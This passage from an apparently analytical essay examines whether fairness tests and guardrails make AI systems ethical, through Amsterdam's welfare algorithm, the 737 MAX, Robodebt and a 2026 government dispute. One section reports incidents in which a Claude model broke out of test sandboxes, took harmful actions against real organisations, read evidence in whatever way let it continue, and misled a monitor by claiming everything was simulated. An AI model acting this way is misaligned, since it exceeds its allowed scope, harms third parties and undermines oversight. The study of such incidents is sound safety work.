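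The equation helps explain why acting on fewer cases can make near-equality easier. If a model wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, it would have to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of such non-Dutch applicants to keep the true positive and false discovery rates equal across the groups. That difference of 2 percentage points might well seem tolerable, but the non-Dutch rate would still be 1.67 times the Dutch rate, and a non-Dutch applicant could reasonably care more about that ratio.

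A tool that looks for something rare, like the bank's filter, will mostly flag the wrong cases unless it is extremely accurate, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that no choice of fairness measure changes this. The paper measures a tool's ability to tell people apart by its likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, which is the Participation Council's figure, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be right. The first version of Smart Check had a ratio of 1.7 for Dutch applicants and 1.3 for the rest.

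This comparison is rough because the city was looking for any error that deserved investigation, which is more common than fraud. It also calculated the model's rates on a set of cases about half of which deserved investigation, and ordinary applications may be easier to sort. Still, the council was right that a low rate of fraud makes it hard to justify checking everybody.

### The correction and the pilot

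The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting its data on past applicants. Among those who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among those who had not needed investigating. In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

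The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and after the correction they fared even worse by comparison. The city had corrected only for nationality, and according to the Pulitzer Center article, the city's own bias analysis never covered whether applicants had children.

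Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, and one that is fair to migrant women may be unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites work by Kearns and colleagues showing that audits of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency, where the overall results for men and women showed no statistically significant difference but hid substantial disparities.

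There was also a question about the city's standard, because its analysts could count a flag as wrong only if a person had decided that the application didn't need investigating. City experts reinvestigated the applications that the first version flagged, which was better than relying on old files, but the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. It draws on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States. The résumés described comparable skills and experience but gave different ages, to isolate the effect of age. Employers called back 19 per cent of the younger applicants and 14 per cent of the older ones.

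Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers, after resampling the data so that both age groups had the same callback rate, similar to Amsterdam's reweighting. Some of these models appeared fair when tested against the employers' real decisions, but those were the same biased decisions the models had been trained to imitate. When tested against decisions that the researchers had corrected for age discrimination, the models had a gap of about 10 percentage points. Correcting individual decisions before training reduced the disparity by up to 60 per cent compared with only equalising the rates, but it required experimental data that few organisations have.

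Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

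Part of the explanation may be that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low, which the city could easily have fixed. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six. With higher rates of wrong flags, the gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

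The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable to the city. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that it made fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance conflicts with what Lighthouse Reports found in the city's own figures, and Lighthouse explains its calculations in much more detail. The claim about bias is easier to accept, because Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

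### Whether the purpose was the problem

De Zwart didn't think a better correction would have saved Smart Check. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool the field of responsible AI recommends on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government may legitimately use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He also told the city that it hadn't shown the algorithm to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

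Fairness measures can't settle this disagreement because they describe how a system divides needless investigations among groups, and a city could divide them evenly while still investigating far too many people. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the real problems were benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and the city's distrust of the people it was supposed to help.

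Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that cancelling it was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers its own tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet answered that the council had always said the existing system discriminated too.

Berkers and Chen are right that the proper comparison is with the caseworkers. That would have been a strong reason to keep a model that did better than the caseworkers, but the pilot gave little sign that this one did. Still, cancelling the algorithm left much of the unfairness in place. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, a letter to the city council apparently from mid-2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias entirely because every human being has it.

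The letter also announced a trial that would add random checks to the usual investigations of suspicious cases. This was sensible, because an office that investigates only people it already suspects learns little about errors among everyone else, so it can't tell whether its suspicions are fair. Random checks would improve the evidence about caseworkers and provide better training data if the city built another model.

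Smart Check shows that a developer who measures bias, corrects it and sees good test results still can't count on the system being fair in use. But it is a single case, with one model and a short pilot, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists. Nor does the case show that a fair welfare algorithm is impossible, and de Koning wanted another 12 months to improve this one.

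Agencies also have reason to keep measuring bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam found the problem within months and cancelled its system. The measurements were more useful for deciding to cancel the system than for repairing it.

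### Language models that give the right answers about bias

Smart Check produced a score from 15 known features, which made it fairly easy to test. Language models are harder to test because they read free text and developers can train them to condemn prejudice. A model might reject a stereotype when asked about it directly, yet still rate a résumé lower because of the name at the top. Its stated views on discrimination are therefore weak evidence of how it will treat applicants.

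Labour economists have a better test. Researchers send employers pairs of applications that match in everything relevant to the job but carry, for instance, distinctively White-sounding and Black-sounding names, and compare the responses. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends doing the same to software that matches applicants with jobs. It cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, who tested résumé screening with language models this way and found many of the same gender and race disparities as in older hiring algorithms. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result is a reason not to accept a model's stated opinions as evidence of how it behaves.

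Even equal treatment in such a test can be misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, warns that a tool may appear unbiased because it is bad at its job, which the paper calls an "Illusion of Neutrality". A program that scored résumés at random would treat every group alike on average, but it would be useless to employers and applicants. A bank could test its chatbot by sending it pairs of requests to postpone a loan payment, changing only the customer's name. It would also have to send requests that deserve different answers, to check whether the chatbot can tell them apart.

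## Whether safe parts make a safe system

Suppose the bank's chatbot passes those tests and every other test its developer can think of. A customer asks it to postpone a payment due on Friday by three months. The chatbot can approve only one month itself, so it passes her request to an employee, who answers the following Tuesday, within the bank's target of five working days. On Friday the payments program finds no postponement on record and collects the money. Her account goes overdrawn, the bank charges her a fee, and her rent payment fails, even though every part of the system worked as designed and everyone followed procedure.

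The fifth premise is that safe parts make a safe system. Systems safety, a branch of engineering that developed as machines and the organisations around them grew more complex, rejects this. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply its ideas to AI. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.)

Engineers in this field begin by listing losses, the outcomes they want to prevent, and then look for hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses. In the bank example, the loss is that a customer pays a fee because of a payment the bank would have let her postpone. The hazard is that the collection date arrives while her request is still waiting. The bank could remove the hazard by making the payments program wait until someone has answered her. A more accurate chatbot or a better filter wouldn't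 help, because the existing chatbot and filter made no mistakes.

Safety in this sense is an emergent property. It depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by examining them one at a time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show how this can happen on a much larger scale. In 2011, when Airbus was already selling a rival to the 737 with new engines, Boeing decided to put bigger, more efficient engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new plane. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added what was in effect a guardrail, software called MCAS that would push the nose back down by moving part of the tail.

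At first MCAS could move the tail only slightly, and two different kinds of measurement were needed to trigger it. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, required only one of those kinds of measurement there, and let it move the tail about four times as far. It could also act repeatedly. The plane had two sensors for the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

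Boeing judged that a false activation would be less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. The agency had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees.

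Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to the good record of a similar system on the KC-46 military tanker. The tanker's version compared two sensors, and its pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls, so its record was weak evidence that the MAX's version was safe.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same plane the day before. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but their report left out details that might have warned the next crew. After the crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March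 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet.

A sensor gave false readings on each plane, so not every part worked. But sensors sometimes fail, and engineers design airliners to survive such failures. MCAS responded to the false readings as its specification required. The specification, the safety rating and the short training all assumed that pilots would react quickly to a system they had never heard of, and the regulator didn't know enough to object.

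The remedy also went beyond the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, pilots train in a simulator for a failure, and Congress tightened the law on certification. A defender of the fifth premise can fairly reply that better parts account for much of this remedy. But the parts improved only after people re-examined the assumptions built into each part about the others.

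### From disasters to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety is about the parts of a system. A filter's miss rate, a model's score on an alignment test and a measure of bias all describe a component, even when that component is one huge model that does nearly everything. They call such properties necessary but deny that good scores establish safety, because harm also depends on who acts on the output, what those people assume about it, and what else it leads to.

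Kroll and colleagues count a system as safe if it avoids the listed losses in every state that its designers foresaw. By that strict standard, good parts could hardly ever be enough. The claim that guardrails are the main remedy for AI's harms needs only a looser standard, on which a safe system seldom causes harm. To refute that claim, one would want to know how much of the harm comes from interactions and organisations and how much from bad parts, which Kroll and colleagues don't estimate.

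Organisations with competent engineers can still end up with unsafe systems. One reason is poor risk perception. Managers may multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and stop worrying, which is the same mistake as multiplying the miss rates of filters that fail together. Kroll and colleagues also see poor risk perception in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, because its developers worried about bias but didn't notice that their own target concealed it. Another reason is that knowledge gets stuck in one team. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was dangerous, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

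Incentives can make this worse. If a company promotes people for releasing products and gives its safety reviewers no power to stop a release, the reviewers' findings may have very little effect.

The company may then drift into symbolic compliance, where it does safety work without reducing the risk. It tests for bias, hires people to attack the model and writes long documents about the training data, then releases the product whatever the results. Kroll and colleagues quote a description of such paperwork as "expensive but meaningless rituals". The paperwork can also do harm, because a thick file of passed tests makes a doubtful product look well examined. A bank could check for this by asking when a failed test last delayed a release.

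They recommend giving some people the job of attacking the organisation's safety claims. These critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. According to experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite, appointing a devil's advocate does little if everyone knows the dissent is an exercise. They also recommend traceable records that connect what a system does to the decisions behind it, so that investigators can find out who chose a threshold and why. Another suggestion is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons. This makes it easier to voice doubts.

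Their best example from the software industry is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. If a team promises to keep a service up 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up this "error budget", it holds back new features. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and they have to account for it afterwards. Because the company has agreed in advance on what counts as a reason to stop, the engineers don't have to argue the point every time.

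This shows that software companies can restrain themselves, at least when doing so saves them money. An outage costs the company money, but when a chatbot misinforms a customer about her loan, she may bear most of the cost. Kroll and colleagues accept that in such cases the pressure may have to come from outside the company.

### Evidence and analogy

Kroll and colleagues offer decent evidence that the organisational faults they describe exist in AI companies too. Besides the health-care algorithm, they discuss the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the safety driver, who was supposed to step in, wasn't in a position to. They also cite studies in which people working on responsible AI reported that their companies' structures and incentives hindered their work.

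Their claims about what those faults cause and how to correct them rest mostly on analogy with reactors, spacecraft, submarines and banks. The analogy has some force, since the faults belong to organisations rather than to any technology, and AI companies are organisations. But Kroll and colleagues pick disasters and look back for what went wrong beforehand. Plenty of firms rush their work and discourage bad news without having a disaster, so this method can't show how much such habits raise the risk. The researchers acknowledge that there is little research on whether documenting AI systems makes them safer, that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study, and that nobody yet knows how well their preferred method of analysis will transfer to AI.

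### Tests that reached the real internet

Several incidents in 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. AI developers regularly test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, usually by asking a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during such tests. In the case that worries the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. It stayed there for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

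An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they actually had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Most of the other decisions about the tests were reasonable if the network was sealed. Anthropic had switched off its filters against cyberattacks because the tests measure what a model can do without them. Nobody watched the runs as they happened, but a test with only fictional targets can easily seem low-risk. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, which would hardly matter if the model could reach only the simulation. The models were told there was no internet, which would normally have been true, and this gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of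 the simulation. One wrong setting therefore left the models' own judgement as the only protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely been relying on a single layer of defence.

The models' judgement also turned out to be poor. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

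The wrong setting is unlikely to explain everything, because a separate incident happened with the internet deliberately switched on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was giving Mythos 5 a similar test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes AISI as accepting that its own design choices enabled the incident "to some degree".

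Safeguards can also interact badly with the models they guard. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews records of other models' work afterwards, would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it treated as true the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Reading a model's reasoning is often a good way to catch misconduct, but here it led the monitor to repeat the model's mistake.

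Other guardrails would have done better. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A defender of guardrails can reasonably say that the filters work but somebody had turned them off. However, people in an organisation, not the filter, decide whether it is on and what has to be true before anyone may turn it off.

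Anthropic's account also gives evidence about incentives, which Kroll and colleagues mostly take from other industries. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded for giving up instead of getting round the obstacle. Anthropic left these exercises out of the other version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably helped to make the model unusually misaligned.

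By spring 2026 Anthropic was also producing training exercises faster than its systems could check them for flaws, such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It stopped making changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the exercises in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, but it hasn't found a single root cause.

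### What better training changed

The organisation does not explain everything, because a better model makes a large difference in the same situation. Anthropic rebuilt the test in simulation, with an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent, and another newer model, Claude Opus 5, in 31 per cent.

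Later results were better still. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

Suppose a company gives AI agents a million tasks a year, and one task in a thousand has a gap in its sandbox like the ones in this test. If the test rates held in practice, the company could expect 390 incidents a year with the older model and 31 with the newer one. Keeping the older model but making the gaps about 12.5 times rarer would achieve the same reduction. Doing both would leave two or three incidents. Improving a part can therefore prevent as many incidents as improving its surroundings, and there is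 no good reason to choose only one.

However, the test rates may not hold in practice. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Models may also behave worse when they think nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

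O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models still reach outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, although they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures at the time of use, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report a gap, made them reach outside up to 96 per cent less often without retraining. Both measures improve communication between the model and the people running it, and communication is what failed in the 2026 tests and the 737 MAX.

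### Where to begin

Critics of the systems view complain that if safety depends on everything, nobody knows what to do in practice. Engineers have a partial answer in STAMP, a method developed by Nancy Leveson and favoured by Kroll and colleagues. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of a system, what instructions pass down, and what information comes back. The diagram includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Analysts then search it for ways the system could reach a hazard, and either redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise or add a control that gets the system out of it.

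The bank's diagram would show the chatbot sending a request to an employee, and the payments program acting without any information about that request. The problem is the missing connection, and the bank can assign one person to add it.

Anthropic's changes after the incidents are just as specific, although the company doesn't describe them as an application of STAMP. It now asks outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task is possible, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

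The complaint is stronger against advice about culture. Kroll and colleagues warn that critics, records and premortems work only within a genuine safety culture, which nobody can simply introduce. They may be right, but this makes their advice difficult to test. If a company adopts every practice and still has an accident, they can always say its culture wasn't genuine. More controls can also complicate a system and create new ways for it to fail, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who thinks extra controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it.

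### Safety by design

Others would rather avoid the problem by building a model that is safe in itself. The best-known proposal, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is Scientist AI, a system without goals. One component would generate explanations of the world, and another would answer questions by weighing those explanations by their probability. Used as a guard, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

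Such a guard might well have prevented the incidents of 2026. A system with no task to complete has no reason to act recklessly, and one that keeps track of its uncertainty should be less likely to mistake a real company for a fake one. Kroll and colleagues also think that designing a hazard out is better than controlling it, so they agree with Bengio more than one might expect.

But Scientist AI would still be only one part of a larger system. Someone would have to define harm, set the acceptable probability, make sure every action went through the guard, and decide when a tester could switch it off. If Boeing had owned a perfect predictor of accidents, it would still have had to ask it about MCAS and act on the answer even if that was expensive. People could also turn a model without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers.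 And if Scientist AI is as far behind ordinary models as Dung and Mai expect, companies may leave it out, much as Anthropic left out the exercises that seemed to make Mythos 5 less useful.

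## Whether a system that works as intended is ethical

According to the sixth premise, an AI system is ethical if it treats people fairly and is safe, both in its parts and as a whole. One way to test this premise is to imagine a system with no technical faults and ask whether anything could still be wrong with it.

A warehouse company wants to pay each worker the lowest wage they will accept. It reads the workers' bank records, with their permission, and an AI system uses their savings, rent and debts to estimate how badly each of them needs the next shift. The estimates are accurate, and both their accuracy and average pay are the same for every group. Each worker gets a true and complete explanation, such as "We are offering you £11 an hour because your savings would last nine days." The system never leaks data or reads records it has no right to, and it breaks no law.

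Most people would probably still say that the company wrongs its workers, because it looks for the ones in the most trouble so it can pay them less. Accuracy makes this worse. If the system wrongly predicted that a woman who would accept £11 an hour was holding out for £12, she would earn an extra pound an hour, which she would lose if the system were more accurate. The explanation doesn't help her either, because it is true and she has nothing to dispute.

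### Changing the purpose, the consent and the alternatives

If the company instead used the same estimates to decide which workers get emergency grants from a hardship fund, nearly all of the objection would disappear. The software, the data and the accuracy would be unchanged, so someone who tested only the software couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The workers' consent makes only a limited difference. Their permission means little if anyone who refused would have got no shifts. If they could refuse and still earn the standard £13, those who agreed would have little to complain about, as long as the company didn't treat a refusal as a sign of need. But then hardly anyone would agree except people who expected to earn more than £13, so the company would have no reason to run the system.

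Workers' alternatives matter for a similar reason. If other warehouses nearby pay £13, few workers will accept much less, so the system has little room to exploit them. If the company is the only employer in town, it can push wages much lower. The company's own alternatives matter too. A firm that would close unless it cut its wage bill has a better excuse than one that wants higher profits, but it could cut everybody's pay by the same percentage instead.

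Changing the system's purpose is enough to reverse the ethical verdict. Consent and alternatives matter mainly because they determine whether workers can refuse. None of these is a feature of the model or its filters, so a safe and fair system isn't always ethical. An invented case can't show how often real systems serve bad purposes, though, and few people would object to many AI systems, such as those that translate menus. A careful defender of guardrails also relies on legislatures, courts and professional bodies to reject bad purposes, and how well they do so is an empirical question.

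### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to demand money back from people who had received welfare. The software was simple automation, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry, which called it "a system of business rules", and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". The case is useful because nobody can blame an opaque model for what happened.

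The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. According to Whiteford (2021), the original aim was to recover A$1.7 billion over five years.

Welfare recipients in Australia had to report their earnings every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. The Robodebt program compared these reports with yearly incomes from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence such as payslips, the program could use income averaging, which meant dividing the yearly income by 26 and treating the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

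Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year, correctly reports that she earns nothing, and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. For the second half, she has a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Based on her average income, she was entitled to only $50 for each fortnight she was out of work, so the program calculates that she owes 13 × $450, or $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

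Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Whiteford later analysed government data for the inquiry and reported in The Conversation that three-quarters of the people affected by Robodebt had received Newstart or Youth Allowance. Only 20 to 40 per cent of people on those benefits had earnings while receiving them. If the others earned any wages that year, they did so while they were off the benefit.

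Counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people, not all of whom paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Some of the harm wasn't financial. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

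The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and didn't comply with the law on calculating income. A yearly average doesn't establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it couldn't prove a debt. The scheme in effect left people to prove that they owed nothing, in some cases with payslips more than five years old.

Checks on the software's output wouldn't have fixed this. An automatic check that the program had divided by 26 and applied the benefit rate correctly would have passed the woman's $5,850 debt. An employee who reviewed every notice would have approved the same debts if the policy told her to accept an average as proof. The lawyer in IDM's article thinks the inquiry's main message was that a human should have been in the loop, but that helps only if the human is allowed to reject averaging itself.

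Comparing each debt with payslips would have caught the errors. But the department would have had to collect payslips for hundreds of thousands of people, and the scheme was cheap because it avoided that work. Even if an averaged debt happened to be the right amount, the government would have demanded the money without proof that the person owed it.

Correcting individual debts didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The New Daily reports that, according to evidence at the inquiry, officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising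 debts solely on averaged income.

A defender of the sixth premise can object that Robodebt was inaccurate, so it never worked safely. This is partly right, because many people would accept the stated purpose of recovering overpaid money, and most of the complaints would have disappeared if the department had charged people only what they owed. Robodebt therefore isn't a real-life version of the warehouse. But the software did what its designers intended. The mistake was in their instructions, and somebody had to question the policy to find it.

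Robodebt is stronger evidence against the idea that existing institutions vet purposes well enough for everyone else to rely on them. The government approved the scheme on misleading advice from officials, and the courts took four years to stop it. The attitude behind the scheme was also a problem. Passages of the inquiry's report reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contrast willingly supporting people who need an income with treating them as a cost to reduce by any available means. Holmes thought Robodebt exemplified the second attitude.

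### Who may set and remove the limits

In Robodebt the government both chose the purpose and ran the software. When a government buys AI from a company, the company may want a say in how the government uses it. Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a bitter dispute over this in 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and on the last day President Trump told every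 federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

The government's case rests on accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. One of his under secretaries said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology creates uncertainty in military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that now forbids surveillance could later forbid something the public wants.

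In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. He says that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, a claim a developer is well placed to make. He objects to surveillance partly because the law already lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

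The department's position closely resembles the division of labour that the defender of the sixth premise relies on, in which lawmakers decide what is permissible and the supplier provides a system that works. Amodei replies that this division fails when technology makes possible something lawmakers never considered. He seems right, but it doesn't follow that a company should decide for everyone what is permissible in those cases. It is easier to defend a company's right to refuse to sell its system for a particular use, especially when the customer can buy from someone else.

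The courts have disagreed so far, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the department was free to choose its suppliers. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The dissenting judge, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,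 and Morse thinks it probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). These cases are about whether the government may penalise a supplier in this way, so they won't settle who ought to set the limits.

The two limits, which news reports called guardrails, were clauses in a contract. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. The version of Claude for national security customers included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

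### Costs outside the product

A filter that recognises abuse has to learn from examples of abuse, which people have often had to read and label. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired a firm called Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors.

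A ChatGPT user would have noticed only that it produced less abuse. Even if the filter had never made a mistake, the workers would have been no better off, because in this case the harm to them came from building the guardrail itself.

Even if the workers' treatment is a question about employment rather than safety, it matters to the sixth premise, which is about ethics. People call it unethical to profit from a factory that underpays its staff, even when the shirts it makes are safe. The remedy needn't be expensive. Perrigo valued the contracts at about $200,000, which pays for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour, so an extra $2 an hour for the workers would have cost about $32,000. Generating training examples automatically, as Anthropic does, may also reduce the number of people who have to read the worst material, although someone probably still has to check some of it.

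### When many people each contribute a little

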